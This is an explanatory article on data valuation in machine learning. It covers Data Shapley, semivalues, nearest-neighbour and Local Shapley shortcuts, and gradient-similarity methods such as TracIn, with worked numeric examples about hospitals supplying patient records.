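# Data Shapley and gradient-similarity methods: measuring what training data contributes to a model, and what happens when providers are strategic

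## What does it mean to say that a training example contributed to a model?

Data valuation is a branch of machine learning that assigns a number to a piece of data's contribution to training a model. The piece may be a single example, such as one patient's record, or everything that one hospital supplied. Developers use the numbers to find faulty records and to decide what to train on. A growing number of papers also propose using them to pay providers, the people and organisations who submit the data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced the best-known method, Data Shapley, which applies a rule from game theory for sharing out joint earnings to training sets. The valuator is whoever computes the numbers, such as the model's developer, a buyer of data or a third party.

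### Training a small classifier

Ghorbani and Zou give the example of 1,000 patients who each share their medical history and whether they have been diagnosed with heart disease. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a classifier, a program that predicts the diagnosis for new patients. A simple classifier might use only age and blood pressure, each on a scale where 0 is average. It multiplies each by a separate number, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of heart disease. The two multipliers are the model's parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, which developers set in much the same way.

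The loss is a penalty for bad predictions. For a patient who has heart disease, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to disease. This loss is about 0.11 if the probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Suppose both multipliers start at 0, which gives every patient a 0.5 probability of heart disease, and the first example is a patient with heart disease who scores 1 for age and 2 for blood pressure. The gradient of the loss on this patient is (−0.5, −1). Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from the multipliers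 changes them to 0.05 and 0.1, which raises the patient's probability to 0.56 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.58. Training consists of many such steps, each on one example or a small batch.

A large enough model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure performance on a validation set, a group of examples not used in training. In this example, the validation set has 200 patients and the score is accuracy, the share of patients the classifier labels correctly.

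### Utility and marginal contribution

To ask what a record contributed is to ask what would have happened with other data, and that takes a rule for scoring other data. The utility function V is such a rule: it gives every subset S of the training data a score V(S), usually the validation performance of a model trained on S alone. A subset considered in this way is a coalition, a term from game theory. The marginal contribution of example i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins it:

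V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

If S contains every example except i, this difference is the leave-one-out value of i, the performance the developer would lose by deleting i and retraining. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to 1982 work on linear regression and notes that even laypeople can follow it.

Every measure of contribution described here depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the data, so no record has a value independent of them. Ghorbani and Zou regard this as reasonable. A patient's record may matter more to a simple model than to a neural network, or it may help predict whether heart disease occurs but not at what age.

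The dependence on the rest of the data causes the most trouble. Suppose that two of the 1,000 patients, Ana and Bea, have nearly identical records and are the only young patients with heart disease. Suppose the validation set has ten patients like them, whom the classifier labels correctly only if it was trained on at least one of the two.

| Training data | Validation patients right, of 200 | Accuracy |
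|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 160 | 80% |
| All but Ana | 160 | 80% |
| All but Bea | 160 | 80% |
| All but Ana and Bea | 150 | 75% |

Ana's and Bea's records each have a leave-one-out value of zero, but a developer who deleted both as useless would lose five points of accuracy. Scoring each record by what it adds to the other 998 patients' records gives the opposite error. Ana's record adds five points and so does Bea's, but the two together also add only five. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as double-counting, and it affects any method that scores examples one at a time and then adds up the scores.

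*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves an extreme version of this. In its model, the data falls into groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner's loss rises by a fixed amount ρ for each group of which it has seen no member. An example's marginal contribution is then ρ if the coalition contains no other member of its group, and zero otherwise. Once every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, even though the learner depends entirely on the data. Real near-copies differ a little, so in practice their values need not be exactly zero. Leaving out a whole group can still do severe damage. In the paper's tests on image features, classifiers correctly labelled only 0 to 5% of test images from classes with no example in the training selection.

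Examples can also be worth more together than separately. For the kind of classifier sketched above, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar inputs with the same label give diminishing returns, while two with different labels help more than the sum of their separate effects, because together they determine where the boundary lies. Leave-one-out then errs in the other direction, giving too much credit. If two records add four points together but nothing alone, it credits each with all four.

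Ana's contribution could be zero, five points, or something in between, depending on which coalitions we choose to count and how much weight we give each one. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest coalition, whereas the Shapley value averages the marginal contribution over every order in which the examples could have been added. Both are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition.

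Randomness in training also makes an example's contribution hard to measure. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same 1,000 records can produce different classifiers. This variation easily hides the effect of dropping one record. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that measuring one leave-one-out value to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so halving the error takes four times as many.

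### Two ways to measure a contribution

One approach applies the definitions directly by comparing models trained on different subsets of the data. It works with any learning algorithm, because the valuator only needs to train models and score them, but it can require a very large number of models. Leave-one-out values for 1,000 patients take 1,001 models even if training involves no randomness, and an exact Shapley value would need a score for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions. In practice, Data Shapley therefore uses a sample of coalitions. Most valuators cannot do even a few dozen full training runs of a large language model. Retraining also gives a somewhat general measure, which *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes as suited to a valuator who wants to know what the data contributes to the learning process, as opposed to one specific model.

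The other approach uses the gradients from a single training run. If a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the validation loss, a step on that example lowers the validation loss too, and the example gets a positive score. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in TracIn, a method that credits an example with the fall in loss on a test case at each step that used the example. In the idealised version, with one example per step, the credits of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in loss on the test case over the run. Ana and Bea would both receive credit, since steps on both records moved the parameters. This approach needs a model that learns by gradient steps, and its scores are specific to one training run.

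The division concerns what a method measures, and methods on both sides use gradients. Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from statistics to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Pruthi and colleagues object that influence functions therefore, like leave-one-out, give little credit to an example that has near-copies in the training data. Some methods fit neither approach. *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that learn a weight for each example during training and methods that use the examples that some members of a model ensemble were not trained on.

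### One record or a whole dataset, average performance or one output

A provider usually submits many records, whose contributions overlap and reinforce one another, so the value of a hospital's dataset is generally not the sum of its patients' values. According to *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a paper on paying contributors to image generators, the gap often widens as the group grows. Treating each provider as one player is cleaner. Ghorbani and Zou did this with UK medical data from 22 health centres, which can form about 4.2 million coalitions. In predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its records made the classifier worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients were unusual, because age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. The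 negative value applies to the centre's dataset as a whole, so a particular Nottingham patient's record might still have been useful.

A valuator also has to decide whether to measure contribution to a single prediction or to average performance over a validation set. Koh and Liang set out to explain single predictions, such as which training examples were most responsible for a model's conclusion about one patient, while data valuation more often concerns average performance. If the utility is a sum over validation examples, as accuracy and average loss are up to scale, then a training example's Shapley value for the whole set is the sum of its values for each validation example. These values can cancel out, so a record that helps the classifier with older patients and misleads it about younger ones may end up near zero on average while mattering greatly to individual predictions. A dispute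 over one output, such as an image that resembles an artist's work, calls for the single-prediction measure, while payment for general usefulness calls for the average.

### Cleaning, choosing and paying

People want these numbers for three purposes. The first is cleaning data. Mislabeled examples tend to get low values, so checking the lowest-valued examples first finds errors sooner. The second is choosing what to train on or what to collect next. Ghorbani and Zou, for instance, estimated the value of 2,000 candidate patients from their resemblance to patients already in the data, and found that adding those with the highest estimates first raised accuracy faster than adding them at random. The third is deciding how much to pay data providers.

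Cleaning and choosing data treat the records as fixed, unaffected by their scores. Paying providers according to those scores gives them a reason to change what they submit. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) warned that payment invites false or duplicated data, perhaps slightly altered to avoid detection. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) objects to paying by test performance because a provider who knows the test data can slant its submission towards it. Yet most valuation methods value the data "as is", as Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*. That was a sensible starting point for cleaning and choosing, but when choosing means buying, a seller who wants its data chosen has the same motive to alter it as one who wants a higher price.

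### Two meanings of "game-theoretic"

Papers on paying for data describe both Data Shapley and its rivals as game-theoretic, but the term refers to a different branch of game theory in each case, which can mislead newcomers.

Data Shapley comes from cooperative game theory, which takes the worth of every coalition as given and studies how to divide the whole group's earnings fairly. The players, here the training examples, make no decisions and are simply in a coalition or out of it. Their Shapley values add up to the score of the model trained on all the data minus the score with no data.

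Mechanism design, the other branch, deals with people who know things the designer does not, such as what data they hold or what it cost them to collect. They choose what to report, and the designer looks for a payment rule that leads to a good result when they act in their own interest. Truthful payment rules, under which no provider expects to gain by misreporting, come from this branch. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) uses mechanism design, which it calls a "game-theoretic lens", to argue that paying sellers in data markets by Data Shapley leads them to misstate their costs.

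A single proposal can use both branches. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses an auction to get buyers to bid what better predictions are worth to them, then shares the revenue among sellers using a cooperative division rule adapted to goods that anyone can copy for free. Its truthfulness result applies to the buyers' bids, not to the data that sellers submit. Likewise, the proof that Data Shapley is the only division that meets certain fairness conditions takes the submitted data as given, so it doesn't show whether a provider could have earned more by submitting something else.

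## How does Data Shapley compute a value?

With three providers, Data Shapley's average over all joining orders is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose hospitals A, B and C can each supply records for the heart disease classifier, and the valuator has trained and scored a model on every combination of their datasets. The utility is the model's accuracy in percentage points above chance, so having no data scores 0.

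| Training data | Utility |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 20 |
| A and C | 36 |
| B and C | 36 |
| A, B and C | 36 |

Hospitals A and B hold interchangeable data. Either dataset alone raises the score to 20, and adding the other doesn't change it. Hospital C's records are weak alone but add 16 points when combined with A's, B's or both.

### Averaging over joining orders

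If the hospitals join in the order C, A, B, then C gets credit for the first 10 points, A for the 26 points that take the score from 10 to 36, and B for nothing. The six possible orders give these credits:

| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 26 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 26 | 10 |
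| Average (Shapley value) | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 16. As with Ana and Bea, A and B each get 0 because removing one doesn't change the result while the other remains.

For n players the same average has a formula that groups coalitions by size:

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / m(S)

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks player i, and m(S) is the number of coalitions of that size that the other n − 1 players can form. So the formula averages i's marginal contributions within each size, then averages across sizes. Hospital A adds 20 to the empty coalition. It adds 0 to B alone and 26 to C alone, an average of 13, and 0 to B and C together. The mean of 20, 13 and 0 is 11. The two calculations agree because in a random order A is equally likely to come first, second or third, and every group of a given size is equally likely to come before it.

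### Four conditions on a payment

Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 per point of accuracy, $36,000 in all. Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the value in 1953, proved that only one rule for dividing such a sum meets four conditions, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the whole $36,000.
- Symmetry: two providers that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment, as A and B do.
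- Null player: a provider that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Few providers fail this test. B adds nothing when A is present, but it adds 20 points alone, so it is not a null player.
- Additivity: if the buyer uses the data for two purposes, the payment for both is the sum of the payments for each.

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) presents these conditions as rules for paying sellers. One reason it gives for additivity is that a market can then calculate each application's payments separately.

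The example shows why only one rule survives. Any utility function is a sum of bonuses, each of which a group earns only when certain players are all present. Here A alone earns 20, B alone 20 and C alone 10. A and B together score 20, not 40, so their joint bonus is −20. A and C together score 6 more than they do separately, as do B and C, so each of these pairs has a bonus of 6. The bonus for all three is then −6, which brings the total to 36.

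If the −20 bonus were the only one, C would have no effect on the total, so the null player condition would give C nothing. A and B would affect the total equally, so symmetry would give them equal amounts, and efficiency would make those amounts −10 each. The same reasoning splits every bonus equally among the players who must be present for it. By additivity, each player's value is the sum of its shares, so the four conditions determine every value uniquely. A gets 20 − 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, and so does B, while C gets 10 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 14.

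The values depend on who counts as a player. Jia and colleagues also consider adding the analyst who trains the model, without whom every coalition scores zero. In the three-hospital example, the analyst's Shapley value would be 20.8 of the 36 points, while A and B would drop to 3.8 each and C to 7.5. The axioms don't determine whether the analyst belongs in the game, and that choice matters more to the hospitals than any refinement of the formula.

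### Dropping efficiency: the semivalues

Symmetry, the null player condition and additivity do not fix the value up to a constant multiple, although Ghorbani and Zou list only these three and state that they do. Leave-one-out and every other semivalue also meet all three. Adding efficiency, which fixes the sum of the values, leaves only the Shapley value, because *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proves that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function are identical.

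Every semivalue has the form

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σₖ w(k) × [sum of i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of k − 1 other players]

where k runs from 1 to n and the weights w(k) are scaled so that, counted over all coalitions, they total n. The rules differ only in w(k):

| Rule | w(k) | Share of weight on coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 others (n = 3) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
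| Leave-one-out | n if k = n, otherwise 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Shapley | 1 / (number of coalitions of k − 1 others) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 11 | 11 | 14 | 36 |
| Banzhaf | n / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 25%, 50%, 25% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | n × E(k + β − 1, n − k + α) / E(α, β) | 89%, 10%, 1% | 19.1 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 48.9 |

E is Euler's beta function, which for whole numbers is E(x, y) = (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!. Beta Shapley has two parameters, α and β, set here to 16 and 1. When both are 1, it is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α gives more weight to small coalitions, and raising β gives more weight to large ones, which brings the rule closer to leave-one-out.

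The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whatever its size. Wang and Jia (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022) favour it because its rankings are the most robust to training noise in the utilities. In the example, it ranks the hospitals in the same order as the Shapley value. Beta Shapley (16, 1) reverses the ranking because it gives most weight to each hospital's utility alone, and C's is low.

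Both papers argue that machine learning doesn't need efficiency. Accuracy isn't a sum of money to be divided, and someone looking for bad records needs only the ranking, which doesn't change if every value doubles. This argument is convincing for cleaning data but weaker for payment. A buyer with $36,000 can't pay out the $37,500 that Banzhaf assigns, and leave-one-out would distribute only $16,000. Scaling the Banzhaf values down to total $36,000 gives $11,040, $11,040 and $13,920. This restores efficiency but loses additivity, since only the Shapley value meets all four conditions.

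### Sampling orders

Three hospitals need seven trained models, and each further provider roughly doubles the number. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, recall that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general games, which puts it among counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values, with a procedure they call Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley:

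1. Put the providers in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first provider's data, then on the first two providers' data, and so on, crediting each provider with the change in score when it joins.
3. Once the score comes within a set tolerance of the score for the full data, stop training and credit everyone still waiting with zero.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each provider's credits until the averages settle.

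Without step 3, this is ordinary permutation sampling, and the averages are unbiased, meaning they don't tend to come out too high or too low. In the hospital example, drawing only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B would give estimates of 23, 0 and 13. These are far from the exact values of 11, 11 and 14, but they still total 36 because the credits in each order add up to the full score.

According to a general bound quoted by Jia and colleagues, r²/(2ε²) × ln(2n/δ) orders are enough to keep every estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Here r is the width of the range in which a marginal contribution can fall, which is 2 when the score is accuracy because a contribution can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For n = 1,000 patients, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the bound is about 212,000 orders, or 212 million trained models. That error would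 still be too large to rank patients. If the full data lifts accuracy 30 points above chance, the average record is worth 0.03 points, and reducing the error to 0.03 points would take over a thousand times as many orders.

The bound covers the worst case, and sampling usually needs far fewer orders. Jia and colleagues tested it on nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar training records. As the training set grew, the number of orders they needed fell at first and then levelled off, while the bound kept rising.

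Truncation saves work because a record usually changes a model less the more data the model already has. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by bootstrapping, scoring one model repeatedly on random resamples of the test set to see how much its score varies by chance. In the order C, A, B, the valuator can stop after A, since the score has reached 36, and avoid training one model. Truncation introduces some bias. The skipped credits must add up to less than the tolerance, but the credits of a harmful record and a helpful one can cancel in that sum, and both records then get zero.

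Ghorbani and Zou compared their estimates with the true values on synthetic training sets of 4 to 14 examples, which are small enough for exact calculation. The correlation was between 98.4% and 99.5%. On sets of 100 and 1,000 examples, they could compare only with untruncated sampling. Computing credits for just the first quarter of each order gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated estimates.

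Their other shortcut, Gradient Shapley, avoids retraining. For each random order of the examples, it starts a model from random parameters and takes one gradient step per example in that order. An example's credit is the change in validation performance after its step. One pass over the data replaces up to n complete trainings, although the valuator must still score the model after every step. A single pass normally leaves a model undertrained, so Ghorbani and Zou searched for the learning rate (the size of each step) that worked best in one pass and found that it was larger than usual.

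Agreement with the truncated estimates varied with the model and the task. In synthetic tests, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.97 for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and 0.70 to 0.88 for a small neural network. It was 0.86 for predicting breast cancer from patient records, 0.62 for sorting pictures of clothes and 0.57 for sorting pictures of flowers. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes In-Run Data Shapley, which computes values during the single training run that produces the actual model.

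Wang and Jia found an unusually efficient way to estimate the Banzhaf value. The valuator trains models on random coalitions, independently including each example with probability 1/2. An example's value is the average score of the coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. In the hospital example, the four coalitions with A average 28 and the four without it (counting the empty one) average 16.5, so A's value is 11.5. Every trained model contributes to every example's estimate, which cuts the number of models the guarantee requires by a factor of n compared with sampling each example's marginal contributions separately. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be written as a difference of two averages like this, whatever probabilities the valuator uses to pick the coalitions.

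### An exact answer for nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training records instead of training parameters. For a new patient, it finds the K most similar records and uses the share with each diagnosis as that diagnosis's probability. Jia and colleagues showed that this simplicity makes exact Shapley values quick to compute.

Take one validation patient, and let a coalition's utility be the number of its K nearest records that have the correct diagnosis, divided by K. Number the n training records from nearest (1) to farthest (n), and let r(i) be 1 if record i has the correct diagnosis and 0 if not. The Shapley values then follow one after another, starting from the farthest record:

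s(n) = r(n) / n

s(i) = s(i + 1) + [r(i) − r(i + 1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

The farthest record affects the prediction only if it is among the first K to join, because after that K nearer records are already present. This happens with probability K/n, and the record then adds r(n)/K, so its value is r(n)/n.

Replacing record i + 1 in a coalition with record i, which ranks just ahead of it, changes the utility only if the coalition has fewer than K records nearer than both. The change is then [r(i) − r(i + 1)]/K. In a random order, record i is equally likely to hold any place among the i nearest records, so the chance that fewer than K nearer records come before it is min(K, i)/i. Multiplying the change by this chance gives the value of record i minus the value of record i + 1.

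Suppose K is 1, the validation patient has heart disease, and the three training records, from nearest to farthest, have the diagnoses disease, no disease and disease. The farthest record is worth 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, the score of a correct prediction. The farthest record has a positive value even though the full model doesn't use it for this prediction, because the prediction would be correct if that record were added first.

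For each validation patient, the valuator only has to sort the n training records by distance, which takes on the order of n log n operations. Because Shapley values are additive, the valuator can then average the results over validation patients. Jia and colleagues measured 0.78 seconds per test image with 60,000 training images, 11 seconds with a million and 203 seconds with 10 million. An approximate version that searches only for the closest images took 44 seconds on the largest set.

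The shortcut's speed depends on how records are weighted and who owns them. If nearer records count for more in the prediction, the 2019 method needs on the order of nᴷ operations. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) reduces this to near-linear time by grouping the coalitions in which a record displaces the same neighbour and summing each group in one step. If M sellers each own many records and the valuator wants one value per seller, the 2019 method needs on the order of Mᴷ operations, except when K is 1.

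Valuators can also use nearest-neighbour values as a stand-in for another model's values, after running the data through a neural network to get useful measures of similarity. Jia and colleagues found that nearest neighbours then predicted about as well as logistic regression, with 84% accuracy against 82% on the million-image set when K was 5. But equally accurate models can value data differently. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 UK health centres for predicting ten cancers, the rank correlation between the logistic regression and nearest-neighbour values averaged only 0.32, and for one cancer it was −0.17.

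### The 2019 experiments

Ghorbani and Zou's tests established the method's reputation, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they used small datasets and simple models. In the best-known test, the researchers flipped labels in three training sets, valued every example using 1,000 separate ones, and then looked for the wrong labels by inspecting the examples from lowest value to highest.

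| Data | Model | Training examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 3,000 | 600 |
| Flower photographs | Logistic regression on a neural network's image features | 1,000 | 100 |
| T-shirts or tops against shirts | Small neural network | 1,000 | 100 |

On all three datasets, Data Shapley found the mislabeled examples with fewer inspections than leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flower dataset but was close to random inspection on the other two.

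A further test used 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large medical database, half of whom later developed the cancer being predicted. Logistic regression reached 68.7% accuracy for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Removing the highest-valued patients first lowered accuracy, and removing the lowest-valued first raised it. The values were computed on one test set and accuracy was measured on another, so the improvement was not just a fit to the first set.

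Ghorbani and Zou also used Data Shapley to adapt training data to a different target. They valued the training examples by performance on a small sample of the target data, deleted those with negative values, and retrained with more weight on the most valuable. A classifier of seven types of skin lesion, trained on 1,155 images from a web search, went from 29.6% to 37.8% accuracy on expert photographs. A gender classifier went from 84.1% to 91.5% on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Only 21% of its training faces were female, and every image with a negative value showed a man.

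These gains are hard to interpret because the valuation used several hundred labelled target examples, but the reported comparison is with the unadapted model rather than one also trained on those examples.

Kwon and Zou repeated the search for wrong labels on 15 datasets, using logistic regression and flipping 10% of the labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. A perfect search scores 1. The average F1 was 0.458 for Beta Shapley (16, 1), 0.411 for ordinary Data Shapley, 0.409 for nearest-neighbour Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out.

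Kwon and Zou's explanation is that a record's effect shrinks as the coalition grows, while the noise in measuring it does not. With 200 training examples, the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples were clearly different in small coalitions but overlapped once coalitions passed about 150 examples. Small coalitions are not better for every task, though. Data Shapley did slightly better at choosing which records to delete from the full dataset, which depends on behaviour in large coalitions.

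None of the scores is high in absolute terms. With an average F1 below 0.5, a person would still have to check what the method flags.

### Training fewer models: Local Shapley

Recent work mostly tries to avoid repeated retraining. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a neural network to predict the values directly. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) studies a method that replaces the model with kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. The paper bounds the error from compressing the table of similarities.

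*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that one prediction often depends on only a few training examples. For each test case, the method fixes a support set of the examples that matter most to it. For a nearest-neighbour model, these are the 2K closest records. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, they are the examples that reach the same final branch as the test case. Examples outside the support set get a value of zero, and the Shapley values of the rest are calculated using only coalitions within the set. A support set of ten has 1,024 coalitions, however large the training set.

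Test cases often have overlapping support sets, so the same coalition comes up repeatedly. The paper's exact algorithm trains a model on each distinct coalition once and reuses the result for every test case and example it concerns. Yang and colleagues prove that any method that needs every coalition's score must train at least this many models. The nearest-neighbour recursion never computes those scores, so the limit does not apply to it.

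For larger support sets they sample coalitions and reuse the trained models in the same way. The speed-ups are large:

| Model | Models trained, ordinary sampling | Truncated sampling | Local Shapley with sampling | Running time, truncated sampling ÷ Local Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 1,126 million | 65.1 million | 0.9 million | 92 |
| Decision tree | 2.8 million | 0.5 million | 0.2 million | 2.3 |
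| Support vector machine | 81.7 million | 4.9 million | 0.4 million | 11 |
| Graph neural network | 28.2 million | 23.8 million | 1.7 million | 17 |

The result differs from the Shapley value, though. Yang and colleagues bound the gap by half the total influence that examples outside the support set have on the marginal contributions within it. In their tests, the correlation with ordinary sampled Shapley values ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

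In the three-record example with K = 1, the support set is the two nearest records. From nearest to farthest, the local values are 1, 0 and 0, instead of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. They differ because Local Shapley drops the credit for what a record would have done in a small coalition without the nearer records. Whether that is a loss depends on how the values are used. When Yang and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour model on just the top tenth of a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 70.4% with records picked by local values and 60.0% with records picked by ordinary sampling. When the values determine payment, dropping those credits changes who gets paid, and the local values no longer need to add up to the original utility.

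### Many providers, each with a whole dataset

Payment is usually for whole datasets, and a data market may have thousands of sellers. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies how one provider's Shapley value changes as more providers join. It assumes that the other providers are drawn independently from one population, and that utility is a smooth function of the average of some features over all the pooled records.

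Under those assumptions, a dataset that joins a coalition of k others shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1/k. The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, so the shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. For n providers the value is approximately

(dᵢ / d̄) × cᵢ × H / n

Here dᵢ is the number of records in the provider's dataset and d̄ the average number per provider. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which grows like the logarithm of n. The quantity cᵢ measures how far the provider's records differ from the population's in a direction that raises the utility, and is negative if they differ in a direction that lowers it. A provider with twice the average number of records and a cᵢ of 10 accuracy points has a value of about 1.04 points among 100 providers and 0.15 points among 1,000.

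Tamine and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, slightly faster than the value itself. Estimates must therefore become more precise as the market grows, since an error of 0.1 points is about 10% of a value of 1.04 but two-thirds of a value of 0.15. Their guarantee for ordinary permutation sampling requires the number of orders to grow faster than n²/(log n)². In a simulation with up to 3,500 providers, the estimators they tested got closer to the formula as the number of providers grew, and permutation sampling did so faster than the guarantee implied.

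The same approximation puts the leave-one-out value at (dᵢ/d̄) × cᵢ/(n − 1), so the Shapley value is roughly H times as large for every provider. In this idealised market the two rules would therefore rank providers almost identically, and averaging over coalitions would mainly make the values larger. Hospitals A and B, which got nothing from leave-one-out and 11 points from Shapley, don't fit this pattern because their market is small.

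The population average of dᵢ × cᵢ is zero by construction, because providers who differ from the average in a good direction balance those who differ in a bad one. An equal share of the total utility is of order 1/n, so it falls within the error term. The formula therefore describes how providers differ but leaves out the equal share each would receive for taking part. With 1,000 providers, H is only about 7.5, so the omitted share need not be small.

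Both results treat each provider's dataset as fixed. Jia and Pei consider hospitals that, because of privacy rules or licences, share a new random batch of, say, 500 records each time a buyer asks. Each batch gives a different Shapley value, so they estimate the value's average and variance over many draws. In their three-player example, two draws give the first player 2.5 and 2.0 and the third player 4.5 and 2.5. The third player has a higher average, 3.5 against 2.25, but also a higher variance, 2.0 against 0.125, so a buyer who pays it based on a single draw could easily pay far too much or too little.

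## How do gradient-similarity methods compute a value?

Gradient-similarity methods avoid the repeated training that Data Shapley requires. At each step of a single training run, they divide the drop in validation loss among the examples that caused it, mostly using gradients that training already computes.

### One training step

Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on training example z, and v for the gradient of the loss on the validation set. A training step moves the parameters w against the gradients of the examples in its batch:

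new w = w − η × Σ g(z)

Here η is the learning rate. (Training software usually divides the sum by the batch size, which amounts to using a smaller η.) For a small move d, the validation loss changes by about v · d, the dot product of the two, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting the step in place of d gives

fall in validation loss ≈ η × Σ v · g(z)

The right-hand side has one term per example, so the credit of example z for this step is its term, η × v · g(z). The credit is negative if z moves the parameters in a direction that raises the validation loss.

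Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the batch holds three examples.

| Training gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Credit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.1 | −0.32 |
| Total | 8 | 0.8 | |

The predicted fall in loss is 0.8, and the example with gradient (3, 0) is credited with most of it. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it measures only how closely their directions match. The example with gradient (1, 1) ranks first by cosine similarity.

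A long gradient usually means that the model predicts the example badly, either because the example contains something the model hasn't learned or because its label is wrong. Dot products keep the length, so the credits add up to the predicted fall in loss and a valuator can treat them as shares of it. Cosines ignore the length, so a few examples with huge gradients can't dominate the rest, but the scores don't add up to anything meaningful.

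The prediction is slightly off because the gradient changes during the step. Suppose the validation loss is half the squared distance from the parameters to the point (0, 0), and the parameters are at (2, 1), so the gradient is (2, 1) as above. The step moves the parameters to (1.7, 0.8) and lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.765, a true fall of 0.735. The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate and tends to be small in practice. When Pruthi and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at each step of training a digit classifier, the correlation was 0.978. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports that the error is generally under 10% for GPT-2, an early language model.

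### Adding up the steps: TracIn

A training run normally passes over the data many times, and TracIn adds up an example's credits over every step that used it:

TracIn(z) = Σ ηₜ × vₜ · gₜ(z), over the steps t whose batch contained z

Both gradients are computed with the parameters at step t, so the valuator would have to replay the whole training run to compute this for a validation example chosen afterward. Pruthi and colleagues instead add up η × v · g(z) only over checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals. This approximation assumes that each example appears exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant between them.

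When the valuator uses checkpoints, it scores every example at the same parameters, regardless of when the example appeared in the run, so identical records get identical scores. The valuator can also score a record the model never trained on, such as one a provider is offering for sale. Pruthi and colleagues interpret such a score as the influence the record would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint.

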